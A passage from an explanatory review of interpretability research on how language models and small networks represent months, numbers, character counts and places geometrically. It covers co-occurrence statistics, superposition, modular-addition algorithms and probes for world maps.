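Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle comes only from sentences that mention two months. They simulated removing those sentences by setting every entry for a pair of months in the co-occurrence table to zero, as if the months co-occurred only by chance. This left the months' co-occurrence with other words intact, whereas deleting the sentences would have changed it slightly. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, computed from the altered table for 25,000 words, still arranged the months in a circle in the right order. The inner products of the months' embeddings came close to the erased co-occurrence values.

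The explanation is that many other words are seasonal too. "Ski" appears more in text about winter and "beach" more in text about summer. Suppose each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is P_i(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is highest at zero. If words otherwise appear independently of each other, averaging over the year gives

P_ij = P_i P_j [1 + K(t_i − t_j)],

where K depends only on the time between the two words' favourite times. This is translation symmetry again, but now for all seasonal words and not just the months. The eigenvalues of the seasonal modes grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only 12 × 12 entries. With enough seasonal words, the largest modes barely change. December's position then follows from its co-occurrence with "ski" and similar words.

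The limited number of dimensions is essential here because, in the ideal case, an embedding with room for every mode would reproduce the erased entries as zeros. A smaller embedding keeps only the pattern that many words share. In a smaller test, the names of the twelve months and ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

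This result brings the first two explanations closer together. The seasons affect what people write about skiing and hurricanes as well as how they use the names of months, so the theory partly describes how the structure of the world reaches a network through text.

### Why capacity matters

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied the role of limited room directly in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. This is called superposition. Because of the overlap, an active feature slightly activates others. Earlier work mostly treated this as noise that the network has to filter out. Prieto and colleagues argue that it can help when features tend to occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" do, because the slight activation will often be correct.

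One test of this view used an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. A network that compressed this to 1,000 numbers arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though none of their directions were at right angles.

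The circle disappears when the network has more dimensions. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations formed a cycle, networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged them in a circle. With six to ten dimensions, networks put the features in opposite pairs. With twelve, they gave each feature its own direction, which left all the features equally far apart even though the correlations in the data had not changed. In the Wikipedia networks, the months lost their order at a smaller size than the Roman numerals did.

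Text statistics therefore don't determine the geometry without some pressure to compress. Such pressure can also come from weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Storing d features separately requires a total squared weight of about d, while projecting them onto m shared directions requires only m. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Karkada and colleagues examined, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens but activations of only 2,304 numbers, far too few to give every token its own direction.

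### Where the text and the domain disagree

The word embeddings follow co-occurrence where it differs from domain distance, as this view predicts and the mirror view doesn't. The curve for the years has kinks at the two world wars, which so many Wikipedia articles discuss that the symmetry between years breaks down. "May" sits away from its place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. A defender of the mirror view could reply that the wars are part of the world too, and that some years really are more alike than others. This is why the domain distance has to be fixed in advance. The displacement of "May" is harder to explain this way, because the verb has nothing to do with the time of year.

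In Gemma 2 2B, the distortion of "May" persists through all the layers when the prompt is only the month's name, but fades from layer to layer when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". A language model can therefore use context to correct a distortion that a fixed word embedding can't. Gemma also represents years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 as similar, because it reads each digit as a separate token. This similarity comes from how people write years, and neither the calendar nor the symmetry assumption predicts it.

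Modell and colleagues found that the years in GPT-2 are spaced more widely towards the present, and this spacing would be a good test of the view. If co-occurrence explains it, recent years should appear in more distinct contexts than earlier ones in GPT-2's training text, by an amount that researchers could calculate before looking at the activations. Karkada and colleagues found that year statistics in Wikipedia are close to symmetric, which on its own predicts roughly even spacing. GPT-2 learned from different text, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they leave the uneven spacing unexplained.

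### From word embeddings to language models

The proofs apply only to word embeddings, and even there they rely on simplifications. They are easiest to state if the table has no negative eigenvalues, but in the Wikipedia data about as many are negative as positive. Karkada and colleagues prove a version that allows for this, and report that the simpler theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well but not their absolute size. The statistics alone also do not determine the distances. The usual word2vec method learns two lists of numbers for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, and a matching change to the second set can cancel any invertible linear map applied to the first. The paper resolves this by assuming a particular random starting point for training.

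For large language models, the evidence is a qualitative match between their geometry and the predictions. Gemma's representations of months form a circle, and its representations of years form a rippled curve. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main directions of variation change gradually across the map, as the theory predicts if co-occurrence falls with distance. But the researchers chose the parameters of the predicted map by eye, and they left out the largest of these directions in Gemma, which separated states with two-token names from the rest.

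Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extended the theory to categories. Their domain distance is the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. On average, the co-occurrence measure M falls roughly exponentially with this distance. They proved that in a regular tree, the largest modes that split the tree separate broad branches, such as plants from animals, and the next ones separate finer branches, such as birds from fish. They found this order in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the lists of numbers the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token. Other researchers had explained such hierarchies by what a model needs in order to change one concept without disturbing others, but Nava and Wyart's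 result makes that explanation unnecessary for the hierarchy's rough shape.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much co-occurrence explains about the activations inside language models. They predicted how the average activation for each of the 1,000 most common tokens changes from layer to layer. In one version, they replaced the model's attention with a fixed table of how much each token attends to each other token on average. In another, they replaced it with co-occurrence counts. As a baseline, they passed each token through the network alone.

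In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between predicted and actual averages was 0.91 with average attention, 0.83 with co-occurrence and 0.80 for the baseline. In Gemma-2, the figures were 0.83, 0.72 and 0.69. Co-occurrence improved on the baseline by only about a third as much as average attention did in GPT-2, and about a quarter as much in Gemma-2. The baseline also reflects text statistics, because the network's weights come from training on text.

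Statistics of this kind seem to matter most early in training. Adler and colleagues took copies of three Pythia models from different stages of training and replaced attention with an average that ignores word order. For roughly the first hundred training steps, this barely changed the models' predictions, even though the predictions were improving quickly. After that, the models relied increasingly on context that the average leaves out.

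### Geometry that forms within a prompt

If text statistics shape representations, new statistics in a prompt might reshape them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" on a 4 × 4 grid and generated a list of words by random walk, moving to a neighbouring word at each step. They gave the list to Llama 3.1 8B without describing the grid. After enough words, the model mostly predicted valid next steps, and the centroids for the 16 words formed a grid when plotted along their two main directions of variation.

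To measure this, Park and colleagues added up the squared distances between the centroids of words that are neighbours in the graph, a quantity called the Dirichlet energy. It fell as the prompt grew longer. They proved that if an arrangement minimises this energy without collapsing, plotting it along its main directions draws the graph. For a ring, these directions are again a sine and a cosine. A low energy is evidence that neighbours are close, but because the energy includes only pairs of neighbours, it doesn't test whether words five steps apart are farther apart than words three steps apart.

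The grid was also distorted, with its centre stretched and its edges compressed. Park and colleagues attribute this to frequency, since a random walk visits the central words more often. Karkada and colleagues' theory also predicts distorted edges, but for a different reason, which is that a grid doesn't wrap around. They suggest that the model calculates something like co-occurrence statistics within the prompt.

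Park and colleagues gave a model prompts that placed the days of the week on a ring in a shuffled order. The usual weekly circle stayed in the two main directions of the model's representations, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. The statistics of the prompt added a second arrangement without replacing the one from training, so the straight-line distance between two days mixes both.

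*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler account of the grid. Some attention heads (the units that carry out attention in each layer) copy information from the previous token into the current one. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour on the grid, so averaging over many appearances of "apple" gives a mixture of "apple" and its neighbours. The post's toy model starts from 16 random vectors and adds to each the average of its neighbours. After one such step, a plot of the main directions already shows the grid. Jerpelea's ring was partly the same kind of artefact.

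The toy model also shows that such a plot can be misleading, because it looks like a map even though the distances behind it contain only local information. If two words are three or more steps apart, their mixtures share no vectors, so the distance between their activations doesn't depend on how many steps separate them. Opposite corners of the grid are six steps apart and corners on the same side are three steps apart, but both pairs are equally far apart in activation space.

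Switching off attention heads in Llama supported this account. Removing the 32 heads that most strongly copy from the previous token broke up the grid and reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.30. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads, which look up what followed the current word earlier in the prompt, reduced accuracy to about 0.40, but the grid remained. So the grid is not enough for the model to do the task. The post acknowledges that the account is incomplete, since these heads are active from the start of the prompt but the grid appears only late.

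*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) argues that copying can't fully explain the geometry. When prompts contained evidence for both a grid and a ring, the more evidence there was for the ring, the later the model picked up the grid. The paper interprets this as competition between two hypotheses about the whole graph. That argument depends on the delay being longer than the reduced number of grid steps in the prompt would explain. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the rearrangement but found that models struggle to use it for later tasks.

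### Circles and maps without co-occurrence

Some geometry appears even when the inputs have no useful co-occurrence statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. Each pair of the 1,000 cities appeared at most once, so the cities' locations could not be inferred from which ones appeared together. A linear probe trained on some of the cities still located the others with an R² of 0.98.

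They distinguish between two kinds of features. A presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "December", and these features form a circle only if correlations and limited room force them to. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude, and plotting two of them gives a map even when the features don't overlap. The intact city network was 98% accurate. Its accuracy was 93% when only the directions for the coordinates were kept, and 22% when those directions were removed. The network had learned the map because giving the right answers required the coordinates.

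## The view that the geometry serves the computation

The city network in Prieto and colleagues' study learned a map because working out directions required coordinates. The third explanation generalises from such cases. It says that training arranges a network's representations to make its calculations work, so they resemble the domain only where that helps. A language model would have a circle of months because moving around the circle is an easy way to add months, just as turning a clock's hand is an easy way to add hours. To support this view, researchers have to find the calculation and show that it uses the circle. They have done so most fully in very small networks.

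### Adding by turning a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap around after a fixed point, as hours do on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a small transformer on such sums. Each number was a separate symbol that started with a random embedding, so 5 was initially no closer to 6 than to any other number. As the network began to solve sums outside its training set, the embeddings formed a circle along their two main directions of variation.

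Liu and colleagues also showed how a task can dictate distances. They considered a simpler network for ordinary addition, which adds the embeddings of the two numbers, E_i + E_j, and passes the total to a decoder that has to name the sum. Suppose the decoder gives a different answer for every different total. Since 5 + 9 and 6 + 8 have the same answer, E_5 + E_9 must equal E_6 + E_8. For neighbouring numbers, the same rule gives

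E_k + E_(k+2) = 2E_(k+1),

so all steps from one number to the next are equal, and the numbers lie evenly spaced on a straight line. This is a scaled isometry that comes from the task alone. For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that the network needs about 40% of all possible sums before this becomes the only solution, and trained networks showed a threshold at about the same point.

The argument fails when the numbers wrap around, because equal steps along a straight line never lead back to the start. Either the decoder must give the same answer for several totals, or the network must combine the numbers in some way other than adding their embeddings.

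Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the algorithm that a one-layer transformer learned for addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised these pairs early on but took about 10,000 passes through the data to solve the others, a delay that researchers call grokking.

The network's embedding turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. These are the coordinates of a point on a circle at angle wa. Adding b means turning by a further angle wb, and the coordinates of the new point follow from two identities:

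cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). The score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113, because a full turn leads back to the same place, so the network needs no extra step to wrap around. On a single circle, several wrong answers score almost as well as the right one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and only the right answer scores highest on all of them.

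Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the predictions much worse, while deleting everything else cut the loss (a measure of prediction error) by 70%. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines of the sum, the network did worse than random guessing. The network never reached this solution without weight decay or a similar penalty. It could also memorise the training pairs, but that requires larger weights. The circles grew gradually, well before accuracy on new sums jumped. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still names grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated this way of tracking a mechanism through training.

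The network can add using these circles, but they don't preserve the distances between numbers. With k = 14, consecutive numbers are about 45 degrees apart, and the nearest neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105. If all five circles had radius 1, the straight-line distance between consecutive numbers would be about 3.7, more than the 3.2 of a typical pair, while numbers 16 apart would be only 2.2 from each other. The usual order has no advantage for this task. If a + b = c modulo 113, then 14a + 14b = 14c modulo 113 as well, so placing consecutive numbers 14 steps apart on a circle works as well as placing them one step apart. The need to add explains why there are circles, but not why the months on a language model's circle are in calendar order.

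A circle also doesn't determine which algorithm uses it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59 and called the method above the Clock. It requires multiplying numbers that come from a by numbers that come from b, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention so that it could not multiply, the embeddings still formed circles, but the network averaged the two embeddings instead. The midpoint between a and b is

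cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, and later neurons only have to identify the line. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions for different answers look like slices. It is the other solution to Liu and colleagues' problem, since the decoder maps many different midpoints to the same answer. Its weakness is that numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. With only one of its circles, the network got 32.8% of the sums right. Using more circles compensates for this, because numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another.

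The same network's embeddings had three more visible circles, but on their own these gave an accuracy of only 16.7%, compared with 99.7% for the three main ones. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the extra circles helped early in training and then fell out of use. So even in a network that only does modular addition, a clear circle may have almost no effect on the answers.

Language models add ordinary numbers in a similar way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods. The models add these numbers with the Clock algorithm. In principle, the straight line alone would be enough for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles make the result more precise, as written digits are more precise than a slide rule.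 In a preliminary test on one of the models, GPT-J, the straight-line part of the representation was too noisy for accurate sums.

### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that a large language model uses a curved representation for a calculation. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Many documents have a fixed line width, so to predict where a line ends, a model has to track how many characters the line already contains. Word co-occurrence can directly supply the geometry for months, but not for this count, because no word in the text means "42 characters into the line".

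The researchers wrapped ordinary prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the model's activations for each character count. The 150 averages lay on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, although a linear probe recovered the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. The model represents the line width on a similar curve.

To find out whether the line is nearly full, an attention head has to compare the two. It does this with an inner product, which is largest when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A simplified version with a single circle illustrates the method. Put the count i at angle θi and the line width k at angle θk. The inner product of the two points is cos(θ(k − i)), which is highest when the line is already full. If the head first turns the count by a further angle θε, the inner product becomes

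cos(θ(k − i − ε)),

which is highest when ε characters remain. The same turn works for every line width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that do this, rotating the curve for the count until each count lines up with a slightly larger width.

This is why the curvature helps. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, a head could only scale, shift and multiply those numbers. The product of the count and the width keeps growing as the line gets longer, so it has no peak shortly before the edge. Curvature also improves resolution. To tell 150 counts apart on a straight line, the model would need either very large activations at one end or very small gaps between neighbours. A curve that twists through six dimensions can keep neighbouring counts well apart with activations of about the same size.

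One head isn't enough, because it can respond the same way at two different distances from the edge; one head in the study could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and their outputs sum to a curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Later layers store the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the words that fit from those that don't.

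Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the curve. Deleting its six dimensions made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, 42 characters into a line, they replaced the average activation for 42 with the averages for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, also disrupted the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break then attended to the "@@" instead. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

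The curve preserves distances well only at short range. The cosine similarity between two counts falls as they get farther apart, drops below zero, and then rises again. Some distant counts are therefore closer to each other in activation space than counts that are moderately far apart, so the curve doesn't preserve the order of distances. Resolution also decreases as the count grows.

According to Gurnee and colleagues, these ripples appear whenever many points that should resemble only their neighbours have to fit into a few dimensions. This is mathematically close to what Karkada and colleagues found for word embeddings, where only the largest waves fit. The rotation also requires a linear map that can slide the curve along itself, which most curves don't allow. Fourier features allow it because moving every point by a fixed amount turns each circle by a fixed angle. But translation symmetry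 in the data would also produce Fourier features, so the two explanations predict much the same shape here. The evidence that the model depends on this shape comes from the heads that rotate it.

Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B did not use the curve in a different comparison task, deciding which of two numbers is larger. The model's activations for numbers were curved, but changing them along a single straight direction was enough to change the answer. An attention head copied the first number to the position of the second, where the two numbers lay along separate directions, and neurons then compared them. Neurons can apply thresholds, so they don't need a rotation to produce a peak. Finding the larger number also requires only the order of the numbers, and their positions along these directions were not proportional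 to their size. Whether the curvature matters seems to depend on the task and on which part of the network does the comparing.

### The circles for days and months

Weekdays and months are a harder test for the view, because language models learn them from text and also answer questions that require counting forward from a given day or month. Many researchers had assumed that models store each concept along a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) investigated whether some concepts need more than one. They searched for circular representations without deciding in advance which concepts to examine.

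Any point on a plane has two coordinates, so two dimensions alone prove little. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, its coordinates split into two parts, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. In the first, a and b are statistically independent:

p(a, b) = p(a) p(b).

A feature with several dimensions is reducible if rotating and shifting it can reveal one of two structures. In the first, the feature splits into independent parts. Latitude and longitude might be an example, if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. In the second, the feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. The breed of a dog, with a separate direction for each breed, would be an example. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift reveals either structure. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates constrain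 each other. If the cosine is 0.5, the sine can only be about 0.87 or −0.87.

Real activations never fit these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues used two scores. One measures how much information the two coordinates share in the rotation where they share least. The other measures how often the points fall into a narrow band around a line. Both are purely statistical, so the seven days would score the same in shuffled order around a circle as in calendar order. A representation can therefore be irreducible whether or not its distances match the calendar.

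They looked for candidates with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They grouped similar directions into clusters and examined the part of the activations that each cluster accounted for. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in order. Of 1,000 clusters, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, but the search turned up few other features that were clearly irreducible and easy to interpret.

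Engels and colleagues then asked the models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 143 of the 144 questions about months and 29 of the 49 about weekdays. Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31 correctly. GPT-2 has the circles, but it got only 10 of the month questions and 8 of the weekday questions right, about as many as it would get by guessing.

In the two larger models, the researchers took the activation at the word for the starting day, moved it to another day's point on the circle, and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the model towards the new day's answer almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation did. When they tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

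The rest of the model therefore gets the starting day from the circle, but it may not add by moving around the circle. Later layers could convert the day into some other form and do the sum there. Engels and colleagues also found a circle for the answer in a late layer of Mistral, at the end of the prompt, after subtracting everything that depended only on the starting day or only on the number of days. They took this as a sign that the model might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm, but they did not test it.

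### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested it in Llama 3.1 8B and found a different method. To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same steps for weekdays and hours, and the same mechanism for ordinary sums.

Llama's mistakes are the first clue that it doesn't add by turning a circle of months. In questions about up to 24 months ahead, it was right every time when the sum was at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If it were turning a circle, going past December would be no harder than staying within the year.

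Feucht and colleagues then used patching to find where the model computes the sum. They copied part of an activation from one prompt into the model's run on another. For example, they copied the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" and checked whether the model answered December. At the end of the prompt, just before the neurons of layer 18 (the model has 32 layers), this worked in 93% of cases for the starting month and 98% for the number of months. Just after those neurons, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patching the answer itself began to work. The model therefore combines the two inputs in layer 18.

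The circle for the starting month was present at the word for that month throughout the layers. At the end of the prompt, probes couldn't reliably recover a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This timing alone would not rule out the Clock algorithm, because the probes covered only the five main directions of variation. Engels and colleagues saw Mistral's answer circle only after subtracting the effects of the inputs, so a circle in layer 18 could have been hidden in the same way.

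Patching between different tasks is stronger evidence. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to output 14. Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but after patching they produced different numbers, and a circle of twelve months could not distinguish them. Patching from months into sums gave the expected number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model never fills in the hundreds digit when it counts months, because the sums are too small.

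This test also covered months questions that the model got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October. Patching from these questions into an ordinary sum produced the correct total (30 in this example) in 63% of interventions. In those cases the model had added correctly and made its error later, when it converted the total to a month.

The sum does use circles, but their periods come from decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary sums to recover sines and cosines of many periods, and the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. The same probes found these circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. A number's position on the circle with period 10 depends only on its last digit. The table shows where three totals fall on the shorter circles, as remainders, and on a circle of months.

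| Total | Month | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Circle of months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | February | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | December | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 14 | February | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Distances at this stage follow the digits of the total, not the calendar. The totals 2 and 12 stand for different months, but they coincide on all three shorter circles and are separated on the circle with period 20. The totals 2 and 14 are apart on the circles with periods 5 and 10, even though they stand for the same month.

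Moving activations along these circles changed the model's answers in all four tasks, so the circles have a causal role. But the researchers had to make the change ten times the circles' natural radius, and the results varied a lot between prompts. Other parts of the activation evidently affect the answer too.

Only 28 of the neurons in layer 18, about 0.2%, perform most of this computation. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, and on questions about up to 12 months ahead from 81% to 37%. Switching off all the other neurons in the layer left accuracy at 86% on the sums and 78% on the month questions. The 28 neurons fall into groups, each of which responds with one of the periods and writes to the circle with the same period. Two of them track whether the total is odd or even. Without these two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the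 wrong parity.

The identities for adding angles require multiplication, and each neuron in this layer multiplies two readings of the activation. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds to the starting point and the other to the number of steps. For example, one neuron with period 5 combines a reading that responds to hours divisible by five with a reading that responds to step counts of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The outputs of the neurons in a group add up to a vector that points to the correct position on the group's circle.

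The account is less complete for weekdays, which have no agreed numbering. The patching results fit best if Monday is 5, but the steering results fit best if Saturday is 0. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days, although the same neurons matter for weekdays too. They also did not study how the model turns 14 into February, or whether other models work the same way. Engels and colleagues found hints of a Clock algorithm mainly in Mistral 7B, so that model could still use one.

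Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later tested the account in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* by training the geometry directly. They asked Llama 3.1 8B which month comes a given number of months after another, up to 95, and it answered 36.3% correctly. Ordinary training on the right answers, using only totals up to 24, raised this to 71.9%. It also made the decimal circles for the total much cleaner, but barely changed circles with other periods, including 12. The researchers then trained a second copy without giving it any answers, only pushing its layer 18 activations towards perfect circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and the number of months. This copy answered 73.3% correctly.

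But when they copied only these cleaner circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement. Training towards the circles must therefore have changed something else that matters more. This fits with the 63% result, because if the model often has the right total and then picks the wrong month, cleaner inputs to the sum can't help much. The same approach worked on line breaks, where training the curve for the character count reduced Llama's average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, while ordinary training reduced it to 4.6.

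### The calendar circle before and after the sum

The computational view is right about addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where the neurons in layer 18 use circles to add. It doesn't explain the circle of months that the same model has at the word for the starting month, because the model doesn't add there. Word embeddings, which never calculate anything, also have such a circle, and so does GPT-2, which can't do the month arithmetic. The statistics of the text explain the circle better, and the rest of the model can then use it to identify the month.

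The circle for the answer appears only after the sum, so it may have more to do with preparing the output. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in later layers, the angles between activations come to match how similar the model's next-token predictions are. If a model that favors March also gives some probability to February and April, this could arrange the answers in a circle, though this still needs to be tested on months. Wurgaft and colleagues steered activations along the curve for the answer, so their results are compatible with the model having reached that answer by decimal addition.

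A model can thus have a circle that is useful for reading a month or outputting one, but do the addition elsewhere. The expected geometry also depends on the layer and the position in the prompt. The calendar is a good guide to which representations are close together at the word "August", but the last digit of the total is a better guide at the end of the question in layer 18.

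## Whether language models hold maps of the world

A linear probe can fit any arrangement of weekdays or months because there are so few of them. Places are a better test because there are tens of thousands, and researchers can check a probe on places left out of its training. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) set the pattern for later work by trying to extract a literal map from Meta's Llama-2 language models.

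### Coordinates from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three datasets of place names and coordinates, with 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City, including cities, lakes, schools and bridges. They gave each name to the model and recorded the activation at the name's last token. Then they trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from these activations, and tested it on places not used in training.

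For places around the world, the probe reached an R² of 0.88 in the smallest model (7 billion parameters) and 0.91 in the largest (70 billion). The scores were 0.80 and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.22 and 0.36 for New York City. Nonlinear probes did little or no better. Asking the model for the coordinates barely changed the scores, while putting ten random tokens before the name clearly lowered them.

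Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a model without a map could also produce high probe scores. Such a model could have a separate direction for each country, all at right angles and equally long. A probe could then assign each direction the coordinates of that country's centre, which would place every city at the centre of its country. The result would look quite accurate on a world map. But in the activations, France would be exactly as far from Belgium as from Japan, so the map would exist only in the probe.

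To check for this, they trained the probe with one whole country left out at a time, then tested it on places in that country. For each place, they measured the proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. Random guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, the error was 0.07 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.16 when it did not. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong position.

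If countries were represented only by unrelated directions, the probe would have had no basis for placing a country absent from its training data. The result is therefore evidence that neighbouring countries share some features. Gurnee and Tegmark called it weak evidence, because a hierarchy of yes-or-no features that cross national borders, such as one for Scandinavia, could produce the same result.

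### What the spelling gives away

The names themselves also contain clues. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes judging every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that some chosen set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom. If R² is the probe's score, the share of the headroom it recovers is

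U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Garg tested the method on small transformers that pool the results of simulated scientific studies, a task for which both reference points can be calculated exactly. When sampling error came to dominate the simulated studies, the probe's score for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Because the data then contained less information, the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The network recovered 82% of the headroom, up from 78%, so the lower score does not indicate a worse representation.

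For place names, Garg calculates the floor by counting the two-, three- and four-character sequences in each name and training ordinary prediction methods on the counts, without using the language model. Nobody can estimate the ceiling here, so Garg sets it to 1. For the largest model and world places, the share is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or 77%. The table combines Garg's figures with the errors Gurnee and Tegmark found when they left out a country, a state or a borough.

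| Places | Floor from spelling | Probe, 7B / 70B | Headroom recovered, 7B / 70B | Proximity error (70B), region seen / left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% | 0.07 / 0.16 |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% | 0.12 / 0.19 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% | 0.26 / 0.43 |

For the world and the United States, spelling alone accounts for between half and two thirds of the raw score, but the probes recover most of the rest. Llama-2 therefore encodes information about where these places are beyond what can be predicted from spelling. The share of the remaining score that the probes recover is approximate. A better method of predicting location from spelling would raise the floor and lower this share, while a more realistic ceiling would raise it.

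The New York scores don't show that the models have a map of the city. The floor's margin of error runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so the largest model's score is no better than spelling alone would give, and the smallest model's is worse. A probe can score below the floor because the activation at the last token may not preserve the whole spelling. Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models might form maps of individual cities, since the largest model did best here. Garg suggests that larger models may simply make better use of borough names and street numbers. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports that a network can learn a city's layout from other data, in this case random walks through Manhattan.

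Photographs offer a way around the problem of names, although they can contain their own clues to location, such as shop signs. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues, 2026) trained similar probes on models' activations from photographs. Models trained on images and text reached an R² of up to 0.8 for landmarks, and the larger ones averaged above 0.4 over all types of image. Models trained only on images mostly averaged below 0.3. One model trained with captions outperformed a model more than ten times its size trained on the same dataset without them. This suggests that models trained on images and text learn much of their geography from the text.

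Beating Garg's floor shows that the model encodes information about a place that its name doesn't reveal. A model with one unrelated direction per country would also beat it, because spelling alone doesn't show that Lyon is in France. The test with missing countries checks whether the model's features carry over from one country to another. Neither test measures how far apart two places are in the activations.

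### From coordinates to distances

Gurnee and Tegmark's data contain one sign that the model's map differs from an atlas. When they restricted the probe to a few main directions of variation, it recovered the north-south and east-west order of places much better than the places' actual coordinates. They interpret this to mean that the model has its own coordinate system, and that the probe needs many more parameters to convert it into degrees.

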